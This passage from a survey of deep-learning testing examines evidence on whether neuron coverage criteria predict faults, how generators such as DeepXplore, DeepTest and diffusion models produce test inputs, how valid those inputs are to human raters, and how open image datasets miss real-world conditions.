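Aghababaeyan and colleagues group similar misclassified images and count each group as one fault. This can change which of two test suites ranks higher. Suppose a model misclassifies 100 images. Ninety are blurred 7s, and the other ten are each wrong for a different reason. Suite X contains 40 of the blurred 7s, and suite Y contains the other ten images. X has four times as many errors as Y, but Y has ten faults and X has one. A measure of variety will probably rank Y above X, so it will do well in an experiment that counts faults and poorly in one that counts errors.

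The last option is to make the faults by changing a copy of the model. A suite detects this changed copy, called a mutant, if at least one test gives a different result on it than on the original. A mutant of the three-neuron network with 0.6 in place of 0.5 gives the same answers as the original on (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so a suite of these inputs can have full neuron coverage and still miss it, while the single input (0.55, 0) detects it. Detecting mutants shows that a suite is sensitive to changes in the model. The original model doesn't have to be wrong about anything, so Kim and colleagues could score images that their models classified correctly.

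### Larger suites cover more and find more

Programmers have also argued about whether coverage tracks faults in ordinary code. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, found that code coverage predicts fault detection only weakly once the number of tests is fixed. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) question neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* and describe their doubts as consistent with that result.

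It is easy to see why the number of tests has to be fixed. Suppose each test has a 2% chance of covering any given neuron and, independently, a 1% chance of exposing the fault:

| Tests in the suite | Expected coverage | Chance of exposing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |

A researcher who mixed suites of both sizes would find a strong correlation between coverage and fault detection. The correlation would disappear among suites of exactly 100 tests, because covering a neuron is unrelated to exposing the fault in this example.

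Some of the early evidence for coverage criteria lacks a control for test suite size. In *DeepGauge*, Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to an ordinary test suite and found that coverage rose under most of their criteria. But adding tests of any kind can raise coverage and never lowers it, so the experiment needed a second suite with the same number of ordinary inputs added.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) raised a different problem. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) summarises its finding that adversarial examples occur throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide up. If almost every region contains some, a program that searches for adversarial examples will find them whether or not it reaches new regions. Its success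 is then no evidence that coverage helped, let alone that coverage would help find the natural errors that users run into.

### Comparing models

Dong and colleagues tested whether networks with higher coverage are harder to fool. They trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained a copy on the adversarial examples from each attack. This gave them 100 models, counting the originals, and took more than 6,100 GPU hours. For each model, they computed eight coverage measures on the ordinary test set. They also computed its *CLEVER score*, an estimate of how much an image can change before the model's answer can change. A higher score indicates a more robust model.

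To compare the two, they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models (leaving ties aside):

$$\tau=(\text{share of pairs that both measures rank in the same order})-(\text{share ranked in opposite orders})$$

Kendall's τ between neuron coverage and the CLEVER scores ranged from −0.16 to −0.29, so models with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust. At a τ of −0.2, the two measures rank only 40% of model pairs in the same order. The only positive correlation was a weak one, for strong-activation coverage on CIFAR-10.

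This large experiment used the same test set on different models, whereas a tester usually has one model and wants to know which of several suites is better. Coverage could be useful for comparing suites even if it is not useful for comparing models. The shape of a network may also affect both its coverage and its robustness. Dong and colleagues report that several correlations differed between families of networks, and that GoogLeNet models, which have wide layers, often gave results opposite to those of two other families.

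Dong and colleagues' retraining experiment is closer to practice, because developers who generate tests often train on them afterwards. They found no positive correlation, under any coverage criterion, between how much the adversarial examples raised coverage and how much retraining improved robustness. They suggest this is because retraining can produce a rather different model, whereas a programmer who fixes a bug leaves the rest of the program alone.

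They also found that the criteria fall into two groups. Neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, top-k coverage and the two surprise measures tended to rise and fall together. Boundary and strong-activation coverage, which both depend on activations outside the training range, were correlated with each other but had little or no correlation with the first group. Results for one group therefore don't apply to the other.

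### Pushing coverage up on purpose

Harel-Canada and colleagues changed coverage directly instead of measuring whatever coverage their suites happened to have. An adversarial attack looks for a small alteration δ of an image x that makes the model h miss the right label y. They added a third goal, which for one of their two attacks gives

$$\min_{\delta}\ \ c\,L\big(h(x+\delta),y\big)+\|\delta\|+\lambda\sum_{l}\mathrm{div}_l(x+\delta)$$

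The L term falls as the model moves towards a wrong answer, and the constant c sets its weight. The second term keeps the alteration small. The last term measures how unevenly the neurons are active in each layer and sums this over the layers, so reducing it activates neurons that would otherwise stay inactive. Raising λ gives coverage more weight in the attack.

The study varied the attack, the targeted layers and the weight given to coverage for eight models: four digit classifiers, two classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs and two networks that steer a car. This produced 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images. The study then measured the suites' defect detection, naturalness and output balance. Defect detection was the attack's success rate, naturalness was a pair of automatic scores for how realistic the images are, and output balance was how evenly the model's answers were spread over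 the possible outputs.

| Property | Results with a strong positive correlation | Results with a negative correlation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 2 | 33 | 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 | 64 |
| Output balance | 3 | 21 | 64 |

The two middle columns use different standards, since a positive correlation had to be strong to count. For defects, 29 results fall in neither column, and some of these may be weak positive correlations. Even so, the table is evidence against coverage being a good target.

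Output balance falls because images of some classes activate more neurons than images of others. An attack that tries to raise neuron coverage therefore pushes images towards the classes that activate more neurons, and the suite tests fewer kinds of answer.

The experiment provides less evidence about test suites that weren't built to raise coverage. An attack with three goals may do worse at the first because it also has to satisfy the third. The same two attack algorithms succeeded more than 98% of the time when Yuan and colleagues ran them without a coverage goal, so adding one could probably lower the success rate much more than raise it. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't call neuron coverage useless, and warn only against making it the objective when generating tests.

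Other work from the same period also criticized coverage criteria. Ren and colleagues cite six studies for limitations such as a weak correlation between some criteria and model quality. The six include Shenao Yan and colleagues' *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020) and a replication of it, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

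### Comparing suites on one model

Aghababaeyan and colleagues took subsets of the available test inputs and checked whether the subsets with higher coverage revealed more faults in the same model. They tested seven criteria: neuron coverage, the four *DeepGauge* criteria (k-multisection, boundary, strong-activation and top-k coverage) and the two kinds of surprise coverage.

The study used Spearman's correlation to compare the subsets' ranking by coverage with their ranking by number of faults. Distance-based surprise coverage had no statistically significant correlation with faults for any dataset or model. Overall, the study concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

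On the same subsets, geometric diversity tracked faults better than coverage did, although it uses nothing from the model under test. This result weakens the case for white-box criteria more than any other, because a tester who can get a better answer without access to the model has little reason to record its activations. However, the definition of a fault favors diversity here. A fault is a group of similar errors, so a suite has to be varied to contain many faults, as with suites X and Y above. Diversity may not be the better guide to the total number of wrong answers.

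### The evidence for NLC

The criticism of the older criteria led Yuan and colleagues to propose NLC, which measures how widely the activations in each layer spread and vary together. They began by checking whether coverage criteria recognise a varied suite. They compared the CIFAR-10 test set with suites made of noisy copies of only 100 of its images. These are the results for one network, ResNet50, as increases over the coverage of the training data:

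| Suite | Images | k-multisection (k = 10) | Boundary | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 10,000 | 8.89% | 0% | 1.03 |
| Noisy copies of 100 images | 10,000 | 40.01% | 1.75% | 0.05 |
| More noisy copies of 100 images | 100,000 | 40.50% | 4.85% | 0.47 |

The real test set scores highest on NLC and lowest on the older criteria. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the older criteria respond to the number of inputs rather than their variety. That fits many of their results, but not those for k-multisection coverage, which on this network seems to depend far more on noise than on the number of images. Using ten times as many images raised it by half a point, whereas replacing real images with the same number of noisy ones raised it by 31 points.

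Yuan and colleagues then tested whether NLC responds to errors. On ResNet50, NLC was 1.0 for the ordinary test set and 22.9 for images altered by one of the attacks, while neuron coverage was lower for the attacked images (1.43%) than for the ordinary ones (2.15%). The NLC comparison is skewed in NLC's favor because the attacked images came from the 50,000 training images, while the ordinary test set has only 10,000. But when they attacked the test images instead, NLC was still 8.6, so suite size can't explain the whole increase.

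Coverage might rise because the images were altered, rather than because the model made errors. To check, Yuan and colleagues applied attack-style changes to 1,000 test images without changing the model's answers. With one of the attacks, boundary coverage on ResNet50 rose by 3.33%, although it had not risen at all for the full test set. A criterion that rises this much when the model makes no errors is responding to unusual inputs. NLC stayed low, at 0.13, which Yuan and colleagues count as a success. But the control suite had a tenth as many images as the test set, so the experiment doesn't show what NLC would be for 10,000 altered images with correct answers. That value is needed to separate the effect of errors from the effect of alterations.

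Their best evidence comes from *fuzzing*, in which a program repeatedly alters inputs and builds on the alterations that look useful. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds or six hours, and a coverage-guided run kept an altered image only if it raised coverage.

| Guide (ResNet50) | CIFAR-10: errors / images kept | ImageNet: errors / images kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (random alterations) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
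| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| k-multisection | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Boundary | 8 / 10 | 5 / 6 |
| Top-k patterns | 5,983 / 9,380 | 7,190 / 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

Images kept by the search guided by neuron coverage were more likely to be errors than randomly altered images (59% against 47% on CIFAR-10), but the search kept so few that it found less than a quarter as many errors. Neuron coverage hardly ever rises, so a search can't follow it. NLC takes continuous values, so it can respond to small changes, and it nearly doubled the number of errors found on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that NLC can guide a search, but it doesn't show that a higher NLC means a better test suite, and the later experiments on language models are less favourable.

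### Errors and harmless noise in language models

Nearly all of this work used image classifiers, but Ren and colleagues (October 2026) ran the most thorough tests so far on transformers. They fine-tuned six models, from ALBERT with 12 million weights to Llama 2 with 7 billion, for tasks such as classifying news, judging the sentiment of film reviews, translating and summarising. They applied seven coverage criteria, two of them variants of NLC. Varying the thresholds and section counts gave 11 settings in total.

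For each classification task, they started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class. From these they made two more sets of 5,000. In the adversarial set, small changes to letters or words make the model answer wrongly. In the noise set, similar changes don't affect its answer. In one example, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" in one question doesn't affect the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" makes it answer wrongly.

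Adding adversarial texts looks impressive at first. On Llama 2, one attack raised boundary coverage from 45.0% to 67.5%. An experiment without the noise set would have ended there, with what seemed to be strong evidence that boundary coverage detects errors. The noise set shows where most of the rise came from. These are the average increases for decoder models, the type that includes Llama 2, in percentage points:

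| Criterion | Increase from noise | Increase from adversarial texts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A tester couldn't tell from a 22-point rise in boundary coverage whether the model had got all 5,000 new texts right or all of them wrong.

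Ren and colleagues report that errors add an average of 0.32 percentage points of extra coverage. Their text also gives 0.28, and averaging the differences in the printed results gives about 0.23. With any of these figures, adding harmless noise raises coverage at least 95% as much as adding errors does.

The average hides some variation. For decoder models, errors raised neuron coverage at the highest threshold more than twice as much as noise did. In 16 of the 33 comparisons (11 settings for each of three types of transformer), the increase was statistically significantly larger for errors than for noise, and in seven there was no change because coverage was already close to its maximum. Coverage therefore gives some signal of errors, but it's too small to use. Part of that signal may come from adversarial texts being changed more than noisy ones, since an attack keeps changing a text until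 the model fails.

NLC did worst. It was never significantly higher for errors than for noise, and it usually fell as the suite grew, for both kinds of text. The version that updates only when the value rises did no better. Ren and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on the order of the tests.

Wei and colleagues found a similar problem with safety prompts, where harmless additions raised neuron-level coverage far more than they raised RACC. This favours RACC, but a suite of harmful prompts can score well on it even if the model refuses them all.

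### Variety and class balance

The same criteria were much better at measuring how varied a test suite is. Ren and colleagues compared their 5,000 original texts with two suites made of slightly altered copies of a small sample, one as large as the original and one larger. If coverage measures variety, the original should score highest and the larger suite of copies second. Llama 2's boundary coverage followed this order, at 45.0%, 36.2% and 26.3%.

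Coverage put the three suites in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases on the classification tasks and in 18 of 22 on the two text-generation tasks. Boundary, strong-activation and causality-aware coverage gave the expected order every time. Neuron coverage often failed to do so at low thresholds because it was nearly 100% for all three suites.

The test of class balance gave the clearest result. It compared three suites: 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from that class, and 2,500 texts from each of two classes. Llama 2's boundary coverage was 31.3%, 32.7% and 45.0%, respectively. Doubling the number of texts added 1.4 percentage points, while including a second class at the same suite size added another 12.3. Coverage followed the expected order in 30 of 33 cases.

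This is a success for coverage, but it is less useful than it sounds because a tester with labelled data can check class balance by counting the labels. Coverage would be worth computing for unlabelled inputs, where Ren and colleagues suggest using it to choose which texts people should label. But the experiment used balanced and unbalanced suites that they had built themselves, so it doesn't yet show that a tester could use coverage to assemble a balanced suite from unsorted texts.

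Varied texts can all be easy for a model, so these results are not evidence that coverage reflects faults. Kim and colleagues had objected to equating coverage with diversity before Yuan and colleagues ran this kind of experiment for NLC.

### Using coverage to find errors in text

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide fuzzing. They started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 variants by substituting synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The coverage-guided versions of the fuzzer put a variant back in the queue for further changes if it raised coverage.

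| Guide | Adversarial texts among 10,000 | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 15 |
| Boundary | 1,815 | 226 |
| Strong activation | 1,801 | 212 |
| Any of the three | 2,045 | 456 |

The last row matches the 4.56% gain in the paper's abstract, which is a difference in percentage points (from 15.89% to 20.45%). The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, which doesn't match any of the results. In relative terms, the guided search found 29% more errors, a larger improvement than the paper's word "slight" suggests. For generation tasks, the combined guide lowered BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference text, by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for random changes.

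The comparison probably favours the guided search in two ways. The guided search can alter its own earlier variants, so its texts may accumulate more changes than random alterations of the original texts would. It also took longer, about 265 seconds for the combined guide on the classification tasks. The comparison fixes the number of texts, but a tester with a fixed amount of time could have generated more random ones.

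The gain for the combined guide is almost exactly the sum of the three separate gains (453). Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the criteria capture different aspects of the model's behaviour. But a rule that keeps a variant when any of three measures rises keeps more variants, and a longer queue of partly altered texts might help regardless of which measures are used. A fourth search that kept the same number of variants at random would show which explanation is right.

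### Why the results differ

Results differ most on whether coverage rewards variety. Yuan and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both compared an ordinary test suite with altered copies of a few of its inputs, expecting the more varied ordinary suite to have higher coverage. For image classifiers, k-multisection and boundary coverage were usually higher for the copies, but for language models they were nearly always higher for the ordinary suite. NLC was higher for the ordinary suite with images, but with text this was true in only one of five cases.

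The type of alteration is a likely cause. White noise changes every pixel and can push many neurons outside their training range. Changing a few letters leaves most tokens unchanged, and averaging each neuron's activation over the whole text shrinks the effect further. The scores also measured different things. Yuan and colleagues reported the coverage that each suite added to the training data, while Ren and colleagues reported the coverage of the suite itself. Neither group varied these choices one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

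Thresholds account for some of the weak results. If the threshold is so low that every suite reaches 100% coverage, coverage can't correlate with anything. In the variety test on classification tasks, neuron coverage was right for one of three models at a threshold of 0.25 and for all three at 0.75. A study that uses only a low threshold may therefore reject a measure that would do better at a higher one. Studies also commonly try several settings and report the best, so some of their success comes from the choice of setting.

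The choice of layers also matters, although few of these experiments isolate it. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the last layer accounted for most of the NLC total. Causality-aware coverage used only three layers in the language models. Ren and colleagues leave the choice of layers and tokens to future work.

Coverage-guided searches can look harmful or helpful depending on the method they are compared with. Harel-Canada and colleagues added a coverage goal to attacks that use gradients to move directly towards an error. Ren and colleagues added one to random changes, which caused errors in only 16% of the texts and so left much more room for improvement. Testers should therefore compare a coverage-guided search with the best available method of finding errors. That may be a gradient-based method, since a tester with enough access to record activations can often compute gradients as well.

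### The case for keeping coverage

The better argument for coverage is that it measures how much of a model's behaviour a test suite brings out, and that testers should use it alongside measures of correctness. Defenders can make this argument without claiming that coverage predicts the number of errors. Ren and colleagues recommend using the two kinds of measure together, and cite a 2024 study by Ming Yan, Junjie Chen and colleagues as acknowledging both the benefits and the limitations of coverage.

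This argument has some support. Coverage changed sharply in the language models when a class was missing, and a suite without one of the classes can't reveal errors on it. But coverage is only one measure of variety, and geometric diversity did better in the comparison by Aghababaeyan and colleagues. The work on language models has no such comparison. Testing whether boundary coverage beats a simple measure of how much the texts differ would be more useful than showing again that it detects variety.

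Coverage may also track faults better when it measures units other than neurons. Kim and colleagues describe the latent-space coverage of Dola and colleagues as strongly correlated with fault detection. In experiments by Tambon and colleagues, prompt coverage was also associated with fault detection among test suites of equal size. A program can get a requirement wrong, so a test that covers the requirement may expose the error, but there is no comparable reason to expect an error when a neuron's activation exceeds 0.75.

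## Experiments on generated test inputs

A tester whose dataset lacks a case can try to make one, either by altering an existing image or by using another model to generate a new one. Most generators search for inputs that the model gets wrong, and their developers report thousands of errors. Some of these aren't errors. For example, if a program alters an image of a 5 until people read it as a 6, a classifier that answers "6" is right.

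### Making models disagree

In *DeepXplore*, Pei and colleagues start from an unlabelled image, the *seed*, that several models put in the same class c. The program picks one model j at random and tries to change its answer while the others keep theirs:

1. Pick a neuron n that no test has activated yet.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective below with respect to the pixels.
3. Modify the gradient so that it only makes changes the tester allows.
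4. Move the image a small step along it.
5. Repeat until the models disagree, then keep the image and take the next seed.

$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that model k gives to class c, f_n(x) is the activation of neuron n, and the tester chooses λ₁ and λ₂.

The three-neuron network and a copy with 0.4 in place of 0.5 illustrate the search. In this example, y replaces the probability, λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 0. Both networks classify the seed (0.85, 0) as "yes". The gradient for changing the original network's classification is (−1, 1), so two steps of 0.1 lead to (0.65, 0.2), where the inputs differ by 0.45. The original classifies this point as "no", while the copy still classifies it as "yes".

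With λ₁ = 1, the gradient would be zero because the two networks respond identically to changes in the input. In practice, it is also hard to find inputs on which similar models disagree. When Pei and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on sets that differed by one image out of 60,000, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the sets differed by 10,000 images, the search needed 257 steps on average to find one.

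At the seed (0.85, 0), the coverage term can't guide the search towards activating h3, because h3 is off and stays off after any tiny change to the input, so its gradient is zero. The term works better on a neuron that is already partly active, such as one that outputs 0.5 when the threshold is 0.75.

Step 3 is meant to keep the images realistic. For pictures, the tester can choose from three constraints:

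- *Lighting*: every pixel gets brighter or darker by the same amount.
- *Occlusion*: only the pixels inside one small rectangle change.
- *Dirt on the lens*: small patches get darker.

For Android apps, the program may only add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and permissions, so the app should still work.

Pei and colleagues tested all 15 of their models with 2,000 seeds each. They found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each model, and at least 1,969 for each ImageNet classifier. On average, a laptop generated an input that caused a disagreement within a second. The generated inputs achieved on average 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random test images, and 33.2% higher than adversarial examples.

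The coverage gain is weak evidence of better testing, since the search was designed to raise coverage and coverage is a poor guide to faults. In three runs of a smaller experiment on digits, switching on the coverage term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues count this as a success because "diversity" rose by 7% to 30%. But they measured diversity as the distance between each new image and its seed. Under the lighting constraint used in this experiment, this distance mostly measures how much brighter or darker the image became.

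### Weather effects on road photographs

*DeepTest* applies nine effects to road photographs and checks the steering angle with a metamorphic relation, so it needs no second model. Adding a constant to every pixel changes the brightness, and multiplying every pixel by a constant changes the contrast. Four geometric effects shift, scale, shear or rotate the picture, as if the camera had moved. The other three are blur, fog and rain.

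The program combines the effects in a search guided by neuron coverage. This search doubled coverage on average compared with the original photographs. The program found thousands of wrong steering angles in three models that had done well in a self-driving competition run by Udacity, an online school.

*DeepRoad* objects that the fog and rain in *DeepTest* look unrealistic. *DeepTest* makes rain by drawing lines over the picture, but real rain also wets the road and scatters light from headlamps. A model that fails on the drawn lines may do well in real rain, or the reverse. *DeepRoad* instead makes its snow and heavy rain with a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones.

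More realistic simulated rain would not show whether the car would crash. Pei and colleagues and *DeepTest* both describe crashes, but they tested the models on recorded photographs, so a "crash" is a wrong steering decision for one picture. In one example, a model correctly steers left on the original picture but steers right, towards a guardrail, on a slightly darker version. A moving car gets a new picture many times a second, so the model might correct its mistake on the next one, or the car might already have drifted to a position that no recorded picture shows.

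### Searching a latent space

Programs that change pixels can't get far from their seeds. Searching a latent space, where a small step can change the style or pose of the whole object, reaches images that are further from any in the dataset. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used a genetic algorithm that gives each image x the score

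$$\text{score}(x)=p_{\text{expected}}(x)-\max_{i\neq \text{expected}}p_i(x)$$

where p is the classifier's probability for each class. An image with 0.60 for the expected class and 0.30 for the runner-up scores 0.30, and any negative score means the classifier has changed its answer. The search goes like this:

1. Generate an image of a known class, and check that the classifier gets it right.
2. Make 25 variants by adding random noise to the image's latent values.
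3. Turn each variant into an image and compute its score.
4. Keep the ten variants with the lowest scores, and recombine and alter them to replace the rest. If the best score hasn't improved, double the noise.
5. Stop at the first negative score, or after 250 rounds.

The algorithm needs only the classifier's output probabilities, and it works with any generator that has a latent space. Maryam and colleagues tried variational autoencoders, GANs and a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. On ImageNet, these extra steps brought the time per image to about 1.9 seconds, compared with about 0.02 for the GAN.

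Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, steer a diffusion model more directly. They leave the diffusion model unchanged, attach a trainable copy of some of its parts, and adjust the copy separately for each test until the image makes the tested model err. They report 20% to 100% more relevant failures than earlier generators in a similar time, and images that people rated up to 90% more realistic. These figures are relative to other generators, so they don't measure what share of the images a tester could use.

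### What people see in the images

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels, even if it looks unrealistic. For an animal classifier, a crudely edited picture of a dog is valid, but a picture of a car isn't.

They asked 220 people to label images from five generators, two per image, and left out images on which the two people disagreed. In the table, the number before the slash is the share of images that people judged valid, and the number after it is the share of those that still showed the original class.

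| Generator | What it changes | MNIST digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels (light, blocks) | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | pixels (faint noise) | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | latent values | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | early layers of a GAN | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | curves of a redrawn digit | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | not tested |

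Every one of these images had been reported as a classifier error. People could read 90% of the house-number images Sinvad generated, but only 9% of the readable ones still showed the original digit. So about 8 of every 100 reported errors were real misclassifications.

The results cover only one class per dataset, the digit 5 for the digits and pizza for ImageNet, with 100 images per generator for the digits and 20 for ImageNet. Human ratings are also imperfect. DLFuzz adds only faint noise, yet half of its readable house numbers no longer counted as a 5. Perhaps the noise built up over many steps, or people misread small, blurry pictures. Ratings of the unaltered house numbers would show how much of this drop comes from the alterations.

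Maryam and colleagues repeated the exercise with 364 people and newer generators, starting from 100 seeds per generator and task. Each cell below gives the number of apparent errors, the number of those images that both assessors found valid, and the number of valid images that kept their label. The results are for the larger of two noise settings.

| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
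| MNIST digits | 99, 73, 36 | 96, 67, 42 | 87, 35, 12 |
| House numbers | 66, 26, 8 | 83, 30, 15 | 95, 22, 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39, 12, 4 | 69, 22, 5 | 87, 54, 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 14, 14, 9 | 85, 71, 23 | 87, 82, 46 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 25, 20, 15 | 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 63 |

Altogether there were 1,104 apparent errors. Of these, 687 (62%) were valid images and 363 (33%) were valid images that kept their label, so somebody has to look at about three images to find one real error. The diffusion model was clearly the best on photographs and the worst on digits. (The paper's text credits it with up to 32 times as many preserved labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10. The counts are 37 and 5, so it preserved 32 more, or about seven times as many.)

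More noise did not clearly make the images worse. For teddy bears, all three generators produced a higher share of valid images at the larger noise setting. Maryam and colleagues think one reason is that they kept every latent value inside the range seen in training.

### Automatic validators

Paying people to look at every image loses much of the benefit of generating tests automatically, so researchers have tried to automate the check. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, train a variational autoencoder on the same dataset as the classifier. The autoencoder should reproduce familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so they treat badly reproduced images as invalid. They set the cut-off at the value that best separates the dataset from an unrelated one, such as pictures of clothes when the classifier reads digits.

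By this measure, an average of 42% of the tests from three generators were invalid, including every test from DeepConcolic. With *DeepXplore*'s occluding-rectangle constraint, more than 90% of the MNIST images were invalid, compared with fewer than 1% with its lens-dirt constraint, probably because dark specks hardly show against MNIST's black background.

Invalid images can also raise coverage. In one digit classifier with 52 neurons, 100 valid images from *DeepXplore* covered 36 neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 42. In 72% of Dola and colleagues' comparisons, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones. Selecting images for coverage may therefore favor invalid ones, which fits Harel-Canada and colleagues' finding that increasing coverage tends to make images less natural.

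Dola and colleagues then added the autoencoder's score to the *DeepXplore* objective to keep the search close to familiar images. On MNIST this produced 5.6 times as many valid tests, and over both datasets the average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. But because the same autoencoder guided the search and scored the results, the measured validity would have improved whether or not people could read the new images any better.

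Riccio and Tonella compared this validator, and another called SelfOracle, with human judgments. The two validators agreed with people on 78% of images on average, which the study describes as a good match. But people accepted about 88% of the images (averaged the same way), so a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with them more often.

People agreed that 75 of *DeepXplore*'s MNIST images were valid and 18 were not. Dola and colleagues' validator rejected 65 of the valid images and accepted all the invalid ones. The SelfOracle validator rejected 60 of the valid images and also accepted all the invalid ones. Some of the invalid images were almost entirely black or white, and an autoencoder trained to draw digits on black can presumably reproduce a plain black image easily. SelfOracle did reject nearly all of one generator's house numbers. Among the study's other images,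 people agreed that 65 were invalid, and SelfOracle rejected none of them.

The 42% figure is the share of tests that differ from the dataset in ways the autoencoder detects. These tests are not necessarily meaningless. Neither validator checks labels, so a 5 that has turned into a perfect 6 easily passes with its old label. On house numbers, such wrong labels were a bigger problem than unreadable images.

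### Generators and the gaps in their data

The house numbers that SelfOracle rejected came from DeepJanus, which redraws digits in black and white. Both assessors recognised a house number in 46 of these images, and both validators rejected all 46. Riccio and Tonella had set SelfOracle's cut-off to wrongly reject only 0.01% of ordinary images. That rate holds for images like the dataset's colour photographs of house numbers.

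The filter in input distribution coverage has the same problem, since it may reject foggy pictures if the training set has none. A looser cut-off would accept more of these pictures, but also more invalid ones. With a varied dataset, the cut-off may hardly matter. On ImageNet, the autoencoders could reproduce almost anything, so both validators accepted every image, including those Sinvad generated, 40% of which people judged invalid.

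The generator can miss the same kinds of images as the dataset. Maryam and colleagues trained their autoencoders and most of their GANs on the classifier's own training images. Keeping the latent values inside the training range makes these generators even less likely to produce, by accident, a kind of image the dataset lacks.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) uses *truncation*, which pulls latent values towards their average. On MNIST, the share of test images that assessors accepted as examples of their class rose from 44% without truncation to 80% with a moderate amount. The 44% comes from only 25 images, so its margin of error is nearly 20 points, but an increase makes sense because images nearer the average are easier to recognise. The trade-off is that they are also more like the images the tester already has.

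Diffusion models may partly avoid the gaps in the open dataset. Maryam and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a public model already trained on a far larger collection of pictures. Such a model may well be able to draw a pizza in fog even if the test set has no foggy pizzas. It still has the gaps of the larger collection, and a tester who filters its output through a validator trained on the open dataset reintroduces that dataset's gaps.

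A tester can also choose a specific missing condition and generate images of it, as *DeepTest* does with fog. This requires either a formula for fog or a generator trained on foggy pictures. Training a generator depends on someone having already collected real pictures of the missing condition, but the generated images still need no new labels.

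## Experiments with newly collected data: how open datasets differ from the world

Several research groups have collected new photographs and retested existing models on them. Using real photographs avoids the doubt over whether a generated image is valid. The models usually did worse than on their original test sets, largely because of how people make open datasets.

### How people make an open image dataset

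ImageNet and CIFAR-10 date from the late 2000s and were built in roughly the same steps. Each step leaves out some of the inputs that a deployed system receives.

1. *Fix a list of classes.* The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000. Pictures of anything else stay out of the dataset, but a deployed classifier will receive them and assign each one to a class anyway.
2. *Search for the class names.* ImageNet's makers queried image search services such as the photo-sharing site Flickr. CIFAR-10's makers drew on a larger collection that others had gathered by keyword. Places and objects that few people photograph and upload are therefore scarce.
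3. *Accept the photographer's choices.* People upload pictures that they want to share, which favours typical backgrounds, angles and lighting, as Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, point out. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, add that the object is almost always in the centre, and that an image search for "mug" returned mugs with nearly all their handles on the right.
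4. *Keep the pictures that annotators agree on.* This removes many blurred or partly hidden objects.
5. *Stop collecting.* Anything that looks different a few years later is missing. Cars and mobile phones have changed a great deal since ImageNet's makers collected their pictures.
6. *Split the collection at random* into a training set and a test set.

Step 4 can remove many pictures of partly hidden objects even if nobody intends it to. ImageNet's annotators were told to accept such objects. But suppose ten annotators look at each picture, and the makers keep it if at least seven select it. If each annotator recognises a clear object 95% of the time and a partly hidden one 50% of the time, the makers will keep 99.9% of the pictures of clear objects and only 17% of the pictures of partly hidden ones. If half the objects in the original pool were partly hidden, only 15% of those in the dataset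 would be.

A test set can miss rare combinations of conditions even if nobody filters the pictures. If 1% of pictures are taken at night and 1% through a dirty lens, and the two are unrelated, one picture in 10,000 has both. A test set of 10,000 pictures then has a 37% chance of containing none.

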